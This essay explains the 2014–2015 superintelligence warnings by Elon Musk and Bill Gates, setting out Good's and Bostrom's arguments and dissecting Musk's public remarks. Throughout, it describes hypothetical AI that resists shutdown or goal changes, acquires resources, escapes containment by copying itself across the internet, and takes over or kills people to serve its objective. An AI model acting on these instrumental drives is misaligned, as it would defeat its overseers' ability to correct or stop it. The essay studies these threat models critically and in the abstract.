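# Elon Musk and Bill Gates on the danger of superintelligence, 2014 to 2015

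## The theory of runaway machine intelligence as it stood in 2014

Between June 2014 and December 2015, Elon Musk and Bill Gates said publicly that machines far more intelligent than people could endanger humanity. Musk, born in South Africa in 1971, made his first fortune from internet companies and by 2014 ran both SpaceX, which builds rockets, and Tesla, which builds electric cars. Gates co-founded Microsoft in 1975, led it until 2000 and later spent most of his time on the charitable foundation he had set up with his wife. Neither man did research in artificial intelligence (AI), and neither was the first to raise this worry. People had been writing about it for about fifty years, but few outside a small circle read that work until a philosopher published a book on the subject in 2014, which both men recommended.

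The worry was about superintelligence, a machine intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Nothing close to that existed in 2014. In December 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a small London company that Google bought the next month, had reported a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It beat a skilled human player at three of them, but it had to learn each game from scratch. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and TextRunner, a University of Washington project, had processed 500 million web pages. Both could extract facts from text and draw simple inferences, but neither understood text as a person does.

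The warnings were about a machine that nobody yet knew how to build, and the theory described what might happen once somebody built one.

### Good's argument

The core of the theory comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better machines than itself. Its successors could do the same. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

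The loop in the middle of the argument is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves its own design, or builds a better successor, which then does the same. The philosopher David Chalmers keeps this structure when he restates the argument in *The Singularity*, where each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

If Good's definition is accepted, the first steps of his argument are hard to reject. The weak step is from machines that design better machines to an "explosion". The first machine might design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor might manage only a 5 per cent improvement, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on for ever. Every machine would then improve on its maker, but none would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good needed a further premise, that the gains do not shrink too quickly, and the argument as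 he gave it does not include one. It also does not specify how long each round of improvement takes. If each took thirty years, the result would be remarkable but hardly an explosion.

Readers who know Good only as a prophet of doom may be surprised by his opening claim, which is that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The danger enters through a proviso: the machine will be the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That leaves the control problem to the thing that needs controlling. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, complained in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* that Good had caught the essence of the runaway and then stopped before its most disturbing consequences. A machine like that, Vinge thought, would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. (Good also put the odds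 of an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000 at better than even.)

### Effort divided by difficulty

Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, tried to fill the gap with *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which Oxford University Press published in Britain in July 2014. Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks, and Gates recommended it the next year. Bostrom thanks Musk in the book for discussions, along with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, so Musk had talked with him before it was published. In the preface, Bostrom says he is not claiming that a breakthrough is near. He thought superintelligence "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, and spent most of the book on what would happen afterwards. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) complained that newspaper rebuttals of Musk and Gates kept missing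 that the concern was about future AI, and instead listed failings of current AI that nobody had denied.

The fourth chapter of Bostrom's book matters most here. It covers the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, whose speed determines whether anyone has time to react. People usually call a takeoff fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes decades. Bostrom uses three categories, which Grace (2014) summarised in *Superintelligence 6* for a reading group on the book: "fast" covers minutes to days, "moderate" covers months or years, and "slow" covers decades or centuries.

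Bostrom starts from a simple relation:

rate of gain in intelligence = effort applied / recalcitrance

His term for the effort is "optimization power", by which he means design work weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by a given amount of effort. In symbols, with *I* for intelligence, *O* for effort and *R* for recalcitrance, dI/dt = O/R. The relation is close to a definition and predicts nothing until somebody says how *O* and *R* behave. Once they do, it is quite informative. Set the starting intelligence at 1 and every constant at 1, and count time in years:

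| Effort | Recalcitrance | Rate of gain | *I* after 6 months | *I* after 0.9 years | *I* after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from human engineers | Constant | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| In proportion to *I* | Constant | *I* | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| In proportion to *I* | Falls as 1/*I* | *I*² | 2 | 10 | No value: infinite at 1 year |
| In proportion to *I* | Rises in proportion to *I* | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |

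In the top row, people do all the work at a steady pace and the system improves along a straight line. In the next row, the system does its own improving, so a system twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort, and the solution is the exponential I = e^t. If the work also gets easier as the system gets more intelligent, the equation becomes dI/dt = I², whose solution is I = 1/(1 − t). Unlike an exponential, that curve reaches infinity at a definite date. No physical machine can follow it all the way, so the assumptions must fail before that date, possibly a long way above human level.

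The bottom row is awkward for Good's argument. The system improves itself with effort that grows in proportion to its intelligence, as his argument requires. But the difficulty grows in the same proportion, so intelligence rises in a straight line, as it did when human engineers worked on their own.

More generally, if effort is proportional to *I* and recalcitrance to *I* to some power *p*, the rate of gain is proportional to *I* to the power 1 − *p*. If *p* is negative, *I* reaches infinity in finite time, and if *p* is zero, it grows exponentially. Between zero and one, growth still speeds up but eventually falls behind any exponential, and above one it slows down. Whether self-improvement leads to a runaway therefore depends on how fast the problems get harder, which nobody had measured in 2014.

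Bostrom's worked example shows how much recalcitrance matters. He supposes that outside researchers supply roughly constant effort, yet the system doubles in capability every 18 months, about the historical pace of computing. This requires recalcitrance to be falling already as 1/*I*. He then lets the system contribute to its own improvement. At what he calls the crossover, its effort equals that of everyone outside, and it then exceeds theirs. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and a thousandfold gain arrives just under 18 months after the crossover. The feedback has such a large effect only because recalcitrance is already falling.

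Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might be low at human level. Progress might depend on a single missing insight, so that a system jumps from well below human ability to well above it when somebody finds the insight. Or the general reasoning part of a system might improve for years without visible effect, until its answers become better than those of the specialised parts. He also borrows an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, even though people see a vast distance between them. A steadily improving machine might therefore pass both within a month or so.

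Bostrom presents these as possibilities. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one but does not rule out a slow one.

The critics mostly disputed the claim that a system's own contribution to its improvement would come to dominate. Grace tried to picture this happening in a real organisation. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company would get 0.05 per cent of its time back and make its next improvement 1.0005 times as quickly. That feedback would be too small to notice. An explosion requires a project to supply most of its own inputs, and few projects are anywhere near that. She also checked whether extra effort reliably produces extra progress, using the example of renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980 but the performance curves hardly responded.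 This is one example, chosen for convenience, but Bostrom has no better evidence for the opposite view. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubted that there was a single thing to improve. In his view, "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental modules, and one project could not improve them all much faster than the rest of the world.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) reverses Good's intuition. The essay, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with reducing suffering, argues that engineers far cleverer than today's AI programs improve them, while a human-level machine working on itself would have no such help. If clever designers make progress quick, the explosion should be happening now and should slow down near human level. The essay also points out that constants matter, since a slow exponential can trail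 a fast straight line for a very long time.

A later paper, Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), makes the sharpest case for rising recalcitrance. Benthall is unfair to say that Bostrom never considers it, since Bostrom's book discusses diminishing returns and argues that a fast takeoff could survive a moderate rise in difficulty. Benthall's positive argument is better. He assumes that any intelligent system needs to predict, and asks how a machine could get better at prediction by rewriting itself. It can calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect, and faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware. It can improve its starting assumptions only by learning, which requires data from outside. Benthall concludes that a machine that can work only on its own code will soon run out of things to fix. He may be right, though perhaps not about "soon", since the limits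 might lie far above human performance. His argument also does not rule out improvement through more hardware or more data.

### Overhang

Both are what Bostrom means by an overhang, and they give a second route to a sudden jump, one that needs no self-rewriting.

A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists when somebody develops the right software, which can then immediately run fast or in many copies. *Why we need friendly AI*, published in the philosophy journal *Think* in spring 2014, treats this and recursive self-improvement as separate possibilities, either of which could make the shift from human to machine control abrupt. If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write, many machines will be ready to run it when it finally arrives. Digital minds could soon outnumber people, and each might think thousands or millions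 of times faster than a person, even if none is cleverer than its programmers.

The size of the jump depends on how much hardware the first such system already uses. Bostrom estimates that a program running on one personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for only a million dollars. A program that already fills a supercomputer could not grow that much for the same money, and he gives this as one reason the takeoff might be slow.

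A content overhang is recorded knowledge, such as the internet, that a machine can absorb as soon as it can understand it. Bostrom imagines a distant descendant of TextRunner that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It knows very little on the first day. Within a few weeks, without any change to its algorithms, it has mastered the Library of Congress and knows far more and thinks much faster than any human.

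The Center on Long-Term Risk has a good reply to this. Before the system that read like a ten-year-old, there was presumably one that read like a six-year-old, and there is no clear reason why that one would not already have gone through the internet. TextRunner was already doing so crudely, and companies have every reason to give a system whatever material it can use as soon as it can use it. If developers use up the overhang before they reach human level, none will be left when they get there. The same argument applies to hardware. A military panic might multiply a project's budget by 50, but that would turn one human-level machine into 50, which would not obviously be catastrophic.

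This seems right as far as it goes, so the size of an overhang depends on the history of the technology, including which piece came last and how much of the rest its makers had already used. An overhang also gives only one large jump, whereas recursive self-improvement continues if recalcitrance allows it. But one jump might be enough, since the same essay concedes that a merely human-level system that could copy itself over the internet might take control of human infrastructure, and that this is more plausible than an explosion.

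### Why a capable machine might do harm

A machine a thousand times cleverer than its makers might simply be very helpful. The argument that it would be dangerous needs two further claims, both of which Bostrom names.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, which does not determine what those goals are. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be strange, but the idea is not contradictory, and a machine does not come with the evolved tastes that make this goal strange in a person. If a system's utility function, the measure of success it acts to maximise, counts blades of grass, then greater intelligence will make the system better at counting but will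 not lead it to conclude that counting grass is a waste of time.

The thesis is about what is possible and does not show that a real machine's aims would be bad, though people who cite it sometimes write as if it did. That conclusion also requires the premise that designers will find it hard to put what they want into a utility function, because a capable system acts on the function it has, not on what its designers intended. Brundage quotes an example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's: a machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

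Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. If somebody switches off the grass-counter, it counts no more grass, so it has a reason to prevent that. It has the same reason to stop anyone from rewriting its goal. It also has a reason to acquire money, which would buy more computers to check its total. To reach these conclusions, it needs only the ability to plan and some understanding of its own situation, not a fear of death or a desire for power. The list holds for a wide range of goals, though there are exceptions, such as a machine whose only goal is to shut itself down at noon, which would have little use for money.

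The obvious safeguard is containment, which means keeping an AI system confined and under its makers' control, with the option of switching it off. Bostrom gives a chapter to methods of control and is pessimistic about most of them. He thinks a superintelligence with the wrong aims would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so they would have only one chance to get its aims right. This argument depends on the earlier one about speed. A grass-counter of modest ability has just as much reason to resist being switched off, but its owner can still switch it off. Bad aims become a catastrophe only if the system is already very capable, or becomes so before anyone notices what its aims are.

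### One winner

The speed of the takeoff also affects who ends up in charge. Bostrom looked at past technology races and found that the leader was typically ahead by a few months to a few years. If the takeoff takes decades, a lead of that size matters little, and several projects go through it together. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts. The first project may then have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

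Bostrom worries mainly about an AI system holding that position, but people could also hold it if they had a machine that did exactly as they told it. The Center on Long-Term Risk was unsure what would happen if a single country had a monopoly on superintelligence. The United States alone had nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union. But AI should allow far more surveillance and control than was possible in the 1940s, so a monopoly might last without a war.

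### Four candidate mechanisms

A man who says that AI could endanger humanity may have any of these stories in mind, or several at once, or none in particular. A runaway mechanism is the chain of causes by which an AI system is supposed to pass beyond human control, and the literature of 2014 offered four candidates:

- Self-improvement. The system redesigns itself or builds better successors, and recalcitrance stays low enough for the gains to compound. Talk of a machine that rewrites its own code, or of an explosion, points here.
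- Overhang. The software arrives late, into a world already full of computers and recorded knowledge, and jumps ahead by using them. The sign of this is an emphasis on machines that copy themselves, or that read everything in a matter of days.
- A harmful objective, pursued competently. The system does what its utility function rewards and people are in the way. This explains the harm and not the speed: it is compatible with a takeoff of any length, and a speaker who describes only this has not said how the machine became powerful enough to get its way.
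- One owner's monopoly. A company, a government or a single person gets superintelligence first and nobody else can check them. The machine may never disobey, in which case it has escaped the control of everyone except its owner.

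## Musk's warnings, June 2014 to March 2015

### CNBC, 17 June

Musk's remarks to CNBC, an American business channel, fit none of these four mechanisms very well. The presenters had asked about his shares in two AI companies. One was Vicarious, a San Francisco firm whose founders wanted to build a computer that thinks like a person. The other was DeepMind, which he had backed before Google bought it. He said he was not looking for a return on either. "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on," he explained, as Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*. Shareholders do hear things that the public does not, but they also help pay for what the company is building, and Musk did not discuss this difficulty.

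The presenters had not expected an investor to call the technology dangerous. Musk replied that there had been films about this, "like Terminator", and that there were "some scary outcomes", which Fortune (2017) reprinted. In *The Terminator* a self-aware computer system called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, and Weiss's headline described Musk as afraid of a *Terminator*-like catastrophe. The longer extract in The Blaze (2014) puts more emphasis on the film's AI builders, who had meant to make something else. Musk said they "didn't expect" what they got, and compared this with the Monty Python sketch in which nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition.

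He did not explain what would take them by surprise, or how the machine would get the better of them. When the presenters asked what anyone could do about it he answered "I don't know", according to Emerj, a publisher on AI in business that has catalogued his statements on the subject. If he already had a theory of how machines escape control, he did not use it on CNBC. (Emerj also found a video from April 2014 in which the investor Steve Jurvetson mentions that SpaceX's data centre has the name Cyberdyne Systems, after the company that creates Skynet. It did.)

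### The tweets of 2 and 3 August

In the first of two tweets in August, which Emerj reproduces, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, urged people to be "super careful with AI" and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* noted that he also recommended *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat, who argues that superintelligent machines could threaten human existence.

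The nuclear comparison is about the size of the danger. A bomb has no aims and cannot improve itself, and it kills people only when other people decide to use it. As a guide to the mechanism, the comparison would therefore suggest something like the owner's monopoly, but there is no sign that Musk meant that in August. He was recommending a book that contains all four mechanisms in a tweet, which was then limited to 140 characters. The tweet is good evidence that he took Bostrom seriously, but it gives little indication of which chapter worried him.

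The second tweet is stranger: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was "increasingly probable".

A boot loader is a small program that runs when a computer is switched on. The operating system, such as Windows, cannot start itself because it is still only data on a disk. The boot loader copies it into memory and starts it, and is then not needed until the next restart. In Musk's comparison, humanity is the boot loader and superintelligence is the operating system, so all of human history would have served only to start superintelligence.

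Musk's boot loader comparison is about people being replaced by a successor that needs them only to come into existence. It doesn't specify how the handover would happen. People might lose a fight with the machines, delegate one decision after another until none were left, or build their successors on purpose. If anything, the comparison suggests a handover without a struggle, since a real boot loader gives up control because its programmers wrote it to do so. Nor does it strictly imply extinction, since a boot loader stays on the disk after the operating system has no more use for it. Musk called the outcome "increasingly probable" but gave no probability, date or reason for the increase.

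### The spam filter

Two months later he did describe a mechanism, when Walter Isaacson, the biographer of Steve Jobs, interviewed him on stage at *Vanity Fair*'s New Establishment Summit in San Francisco. IBTimes' *Elon Musk* dates the interview to Wednesday 8 October, and the Daily Caller's *Elon Musk* (2014) also has Wednesday night, but Emerj says that it took place on 6 October and that the video went up on the 8th. The 8th is more likely, because the reporters were writing within a day or so and Emerj was compiling a catalogue later.

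The wording of Musk's warning matters more than its date, because the most widely copied version changes the argument. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, quotes Musk as saying, "I don't think anyone realizes how quickly artificial intelligence is advancing." The quotation continues directly with "Particularly if [the machine is] involved in recursive self-improvement", and then mentions a utility function that is "detrimental to humanity" and a "very bad effect". Cook, in *ELON MUSK*, and IBTimes printed the same words with the same square brackets. All three are surely copies of one original, so they count as one source.

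On that reading, the part of the remark about self-improvement describes how fast AI is progressing. The remark then means that AI is advancing quickly, particularly if it is improving itself, which almost suggests that it was already doing so in 2014.

Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans* has a fuller version, in which these are two separate answers. Musk said that AI was advancing much faster than almost anyone realised, even in Silicon Valley. Isaacson then asked why that was dangerous. Musk replied that a superintelligent machine, "particularly if it's engaged in recursive self-improvement", would have a very bad effect if its utility function was harmful to humanity. Emerj, working from the video, also places Isaacson's question between the two answers. The Daily Caller leaves out the question and reorders the phrases, but keeps the reference to superintelligence.

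| Version | What comes just before "particularly if" | Does the quotation mention superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Geier, Cook, IBTimes | How quickly AI is advancing | No |
| The Daily Caller | "People really have no idea", then an omission | Yes, a few words later |
| Shortlist | A superintelligent machine | Yes |
| Emerj | A superintelligence | Yes |

The short version omits Isaacson's question, and with it the mention of superintelligence, so somebody had to add "the machine" in square brackets to show what Musk was talking about. As a result of the omission, Geier went on to ask which existing technology might give rise to such a horror, and answered that it could be the program that deletes your junk mail. Musk was talking about a hypothetical machine, far more intelligent than any human, that had been given the task of dealing with junk mail.

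In the fuller versions of Musk's most explicit statement of 2014, "particularly if" introduces recursive self-improvement as something that would make the danger worse. His argument does not require it, because a superintelligence with a harmful objective is enough to cause the very bad effect.

He then gave the example. Suppose that the machine's function is just "something like getting rid of spam e-mail", and it works out that the best way to do this is to get rid of humans. The audience laughed. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

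1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. Its utility function rewards it for reducing spam and for nothing else.
3. Removing people reduces spam by more than anything else the machine could do.
4. The machine is able to remove people, and they are unable to stop it.
5. The machine does whatever scores best on its utility function.

If all five hold, it removes people. They are not equally good.

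The first is a supposition, which was reasonable for Musk to make because Isaacson had asked about the dangers of further progress, not existing ones.

The second uses a small job to make the point vivid, so it is not a serious objection that nobody would give a superintelligence that job. A better objection is that real spam filters do not have this goal. A filter sorts messages, and its makers judge it by how many it sorts correctly. If it earned a point for each correct decision, it could score more when people sent more messages, including spam. The machine in the example has a different objective, which is to reduce the amount of spam in the world, so real spam filters are not going to kill anyone even if Musk was right about everything else.

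The third premise is the weakest. Suppose that people send 100 billion spam messages a day and the machine catches 99.9 per cent of them. Then 100 million get through. The machine can bring that number to zero by getting rid of the senders, or by catching the last 0.1 per cent, and a superintelligence ought to be able to recognise an advertisement for pills. If the function counts spam that reaches an inbox, perfect filtering scores exactly as well as human extinction and is a great deal less trouble. Switching off the world's mail servers would work too. (Hijacked computers send much of the world's spam and would presumably carry on for a while without us.)

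The example can be repaired by having the function count every spam message anyone sends from now on. Switching off the servers would then not be enough, because people would switch them on again, and as long as people exist there is some chance of spam. Exterminating people would score slightly higher than the alternatives, and a maximising system would choose it even for that small gain. But this requires a more carefully specified function than the one Musk mentioned in passing to a laughing audience, and much of the danger would come from the machine's incentive to prevent interference rather than from the goal of eliminating spam. This is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, and the same incentive would arise from a great many other goals.

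Only the fourth premise concerns the program's power. A program on a mail server can delete mail, and its objective might give it a reason to kill the users too, but not the means to do it. Recursive self-improvement might supply the means, if a spam filter could redesign itself until it was cleverer than everybody. Musk mentioned self-improvement but did not connect it to the spam example. The Daily Caller's reporter mistook it for the machine's goal, writing that the AI might wipe out humanity as the most logical solution "for self-improvement", although in the quotation printed in the same article the machine kills people to get rid of spam.

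A machine that clever would probably know that its owners wanted nothing of the kind, which is the usual objection to the fifth premise, but like the grass-counter it would act only on its utility function. It is much less clear whether anyone would build a superintelligence around one fixed function, or whether it would pursue that function so single-mindedly, and Musk said nothing that evening that helps settle either question.

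Emerj compares Musk's spam example with one that Bostrom published in 2003, about a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. That machine also kills everyone, because human bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Musk's version is funnier and easier to grasp, but it proves less. More raw material helps with almost any goal, so the paperclip argument also applies to machines designed to build bridges or calculate digits of pi. In Musk's example, people die because they are the source of the spam that the machine is meant to eliminate, so the argument doesn't extend to a machine that sorts holiday photographs.

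Isaacson also brought up Mars, where Musk had long said he wanted to retire. Musk did not think going there would help, because an apocalypse of this sort "may follow people from Earth". This rules out some of the milder readings of his warnings, such as an industrial accident or a stock-market crash, which would not follow people to Mars. He was imagining something that could act across interplanetary distances and would have a reason to. The repaired version of the spam function would have a reason to pursue colonists, since they would presumably also have email.

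### The demon

On Friday 24 October Musk spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at a symposium for the centenary of its aeronautics and astronautics department. The head of the department, Jaime Peraire, interviewed him. SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014* names Peraire as the interviewer, and the caption of a photograph published by MIT News says it shows him speaking to Musk. IBTimes' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* mistakenly describes an 80-minute conversation between Musk and Rafael Reif, the university's president, possibly because Reif addressed the symposium on its third day.

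Neither of them asked about AI. Most of the session was about rockets, Mars and electric cars, and the famous remark came after an hour and seven minutes, in reply to an audience member. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* has a transcript. The questioner asked whether Musk planned to enter the field, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was anywhere near ready for "primetime", but Musk answered only the second question.

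Musk thought people should be very careful about artificial intelligence. He guessed that it was "probably" the biggest threat to humanity's survival. He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, to make sure that "we don't do something very foolish".

Musk hedged heavily in his two or three sentences on regulation, and press reports dropped almost all of the hedging. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework. IBTimes reported that he had called on governments to begin regulating. Salon (2014) reported that he had strongly suggested there must be "strict regulations", just above what it described as his full answer. Even Emerj, which set out to record exactly what he said, dropped "increasingly"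 and replaced "maybe" with an ellipsis. Musk did want oversight, or was coming round to it, but he had not proposed any framework or indicated what a regulator would inspect or forbid.

Musk said that with AI "we're summoning the demon". He added that in the stories, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it "doesn't work out".

In the story, the magician draws a pentagram, a five-pointed star, on the floor to confine the demon and has holy water to drive it back if it misbehaves. He has thought about safety, but he trusts these precautions too much. This goes further than Musk's comments on CNBC, which described builders who failed to expect trouble.

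Musk's demon image leaves out self-improvement. The demon arrives from elsewhere at full strength, rather than starting small and redesigning itself, and the only open question is whether the pentagram will hold. The image also leaves out Musk's earlier account of harmful objectives, and even conflicts with it. Demons are malevolent, but his spam example, given sixteen days earlier, was meant to show that a machine could kill everybody without malice. A listener who had heard only the MIT remark could reasonably have concluded that Musk expected AI to be evil.

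(Emerj wonders whether the image came from *Daemon*, a novel by Daniel Suarez that comes up beneath Musk's August tweet. That is possible, but stories about magicians who overestimate their pentagrams are not hard to find.)

Somebody then asked whether this meant that no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars. HAL is the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew. "HAL 9000 would be easy," Musk said. He said the real thing would be far more complex and would put HAL to shame, and that HAL was "like a puppy dog" by comparison. This is a fair point about containment, because one man is able to switch HAL off in the film. The surviving astronaut climbs into HAL's memory room and disconnects it one module at a time while HAL pleads with him. Musk may not have had that scene in mind, but it fits his description of HAL as "easy".

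### The comment on Edge

The next statement was not supposed to be public. Edge.org is a website on which the literary agent John Brockman publishes essays and conversations by scientists. In November 2014 a comment appeared there under Musk's name, beneath a piece called *The Myth of AI*, and soon disappeared again. The text survives because readers had copied it, and *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum thread, reproduces it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle the whole range of tasks that people can. Narrow AI does one kind of thing.)

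Musk wrote that progress in AI, not counting narrow AI, was "incredibly fast". He said it was growing "at a pace close to exponential", and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. He placed the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most", and said he was not crying wolf about something he did not understand.

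Several people on the forum doubted that Musk had written the comment. One suspected that a crank had emailed Edge in his name, and thought "10 years at most" was too overconfident and inarticulate to be his. Another pointed out that anyone could fake a screenshot of a deleted comment. In favor of its authenticity, Musk already had a biography on the site. IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* then reported that his spokespeople had confirmed the comment was authentic. He had meant to email it to Brockman, not publish it. An update on the forum cited an article reporting that the comment was genuine and that Musk would write something longer on the subject.

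If the comment was meant to be private, Musk could have deleted it without having changed his mind. That is a convenient explanation for a spokesperson to give about an embarrassing forecast, but someone who wanted to disown the forecast would more naturally have denied writing it. The comment is better treated as a candid private opinion, which also makes it more interesting than a remark prepared for a stage audience.

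"Something seriously dangerous" could mean something short of superintelligence. The first poster on the forum observed that there is a lot of room between the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices down and up again within minutes, and the end of the world. Others suggested that AI might help black-market chemists or put a tenth of the workforce out of a job, either of which would make the forecast true. But Musk had ruled out narrow AI in his first sentence and ended with "digital superintelligences", so he seems to have meant something near the top of that range. The forecast's deadlines fall in November 2019 and November 2024.

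His evidence was what he had seen or heard at DeepMind, which an outsider could not check. It may also have been getting old, since Google had bought the company ten months earlier and he was no longer one of its investors. Somebody on the forum who asked what at DeepMind could justify such alarm was pointed to work the company had already published: its learning systems for games, and the Neural Turing Machine, a neural network with a separate memory it can read and write. A forum member who said he had a technical background in AI thought the remaining hurdles would take far longer than five or ten years. Another guessed that Musk had been talking to Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, who expected general AI much sooner than most people did.

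Musk used "exponential" to describe the pace of AI research done by people, not AI improving itself. Computing power had grown exponentially for decades without any computer designing its own successor, and exponential progress in AI could happen the same way. That progress would make the dangerous machine arrive sooner, but it would not affect what the machine did.

In the second half of the comment, Musk wrote that the leading AI companies had "taken great steps to ensure safety" and recognised the danger. He said they believed they could shape and control superintelligent machines and stop "bad ones from escaping into the Internet". He concluded that it was not yet clear whether they were right.

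This repeats the demon comparison in literal terms and is more informative. Shaping a superintelligence presumably means giving it a good objective, and preventing escape means containment. The companies therefore have two lines of defence, and the second matters only if the first fails. Musk doubted the arrangement as a whole. He did not explain what would happen after an escape, but the reason to fear it is fairly clear. A system's makers can switch it off while it runs only on their own computers, but no single switch would stop it once it had copied itself to other people's machines around the world. It could do that on existing hardware without first becoming more intelligent, so escape is related to overhang at least as much as to self-improvement.

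In November 2014 he also wrote of "superintelligences", in the plural, and attributed them to several companies, so he was not describing a world in which the first project to succeed takes everything.

### "Not immediate"

About two months later, Musk took questions from users of Reddit, an internet forum. One asked whether the technological singularity, the idea that AI will overtake humans and escape their control, was just hype. "The timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned," he answered, and he wanted a lot more work on AI safety. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* ran this under a headline saying, in effect, that robots would not kill us all just yet. The Blaze (2015) later set the answer beside one from Gates, who spoke of decades.

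Musk had gone from "five years" to "not immediate" in a couple of months, which looks like a retreat. The two statements are literally consistent, since five years is not immediate. The Reddit user had also asked about the singularity, a bigger event than "something seriously dangerous", and Musk could have expected it to come much later than the danger. Even so, few people who thought a catastrophe might be five years off would call it "not immediate". He may have reconsidered after the publicity in November, or he may have been blunter in an email to an acquaintance than in front of a large audience. There is too little evidence to tell which. Anyone who quotes "10 years at most" as Musk's considered public forecast should at least quote the other answer with it.

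### StarTalk

Musk mentioned AI self-improvement only in passing in his spam example, but he emphasised it in an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson for the programme StarTalk. StarTalk's *Sunday* (2015) announced the interview for the next day, 22 March. Tyson had recorded it earlier at SpaceX's headquarters in California.

Musk said that he was "quite worried about artificial super intelligence these days" and repeated the comparison with nuclear weapons. He feared a digital superintelligence that could go into "rapid recursive self improvement in a non-logarithmic way". The sources differ on what came next. Motherboard prints one continuous sentence, in which Musk says that such a machine could reprogram itself to be smarter, iterate very quickly and do so "24 hours a day on millions of computers", and "then that's all she wrote". The programme's own transcript, in StarTalk's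 *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, is rougher and does not label the speakers. There the sentence breaks off halfway. Somebody, evidently Tyson, adds "And it's self-learning", somebody says yes, and the part about reprogramming follows. Those words may be Musk's, or Tyson's paraphrase with Musk agreeing. Musk accepted the description either way, but it is not safe to attribute to him alone the passage that sounds most like Good's argument, including the hint of hardware overhang in "millions of computers".

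"Non-logarithmic" is an odd but revealing term, because it excludes self-improvement that keeps slowing down. On a logarithmic curve, each step takes a fixed multiple of the previous step's time. If the first improvement takes a month and the multiple is ten, the second takes ten months, the third more than eight years and the fourth more than eighty. Such a machine would be improving itself recursively, as Good described, but so slowly that nobody would need to worry about it. In Bostrom's relation, dI/dt = O/R, this happens when recalcitrance grows exponentially relative to effort as intelligence rises, so that dI/dt = e^(−I) and I = ln(1 + t).

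Musk seems to have understood that recursive self-improvement can slow down, and he limited his warning to the case in which it does not. Strictly speaking, linear growth is also non-logarithmic, and it is not an explosion, but he presumably meant growth that keeps accelerating. He gave no reason to expect such acceleration, a premise that Good also left out.

If that happened, he said, "we will be like a pet labrador if we're lucky". Motherboard presents this as his answer when Tyson asked whether the machines would domesticate us, but in StarTalk's transcript the labrador remark comes first and leads to the talk of domestication. Unlike the boot loader comparison, this one still leaves humans a place alongside the machines.

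Musk then returned to the utility function, which he called "of stupendous importance", and gave a better example than spam. If the designers chose human happiness, the machine might conclude that it should kill all unhappy humans, or capture everyone and inject their brains with dopamine and serotonin, two chemicals that brain cells use as signals.

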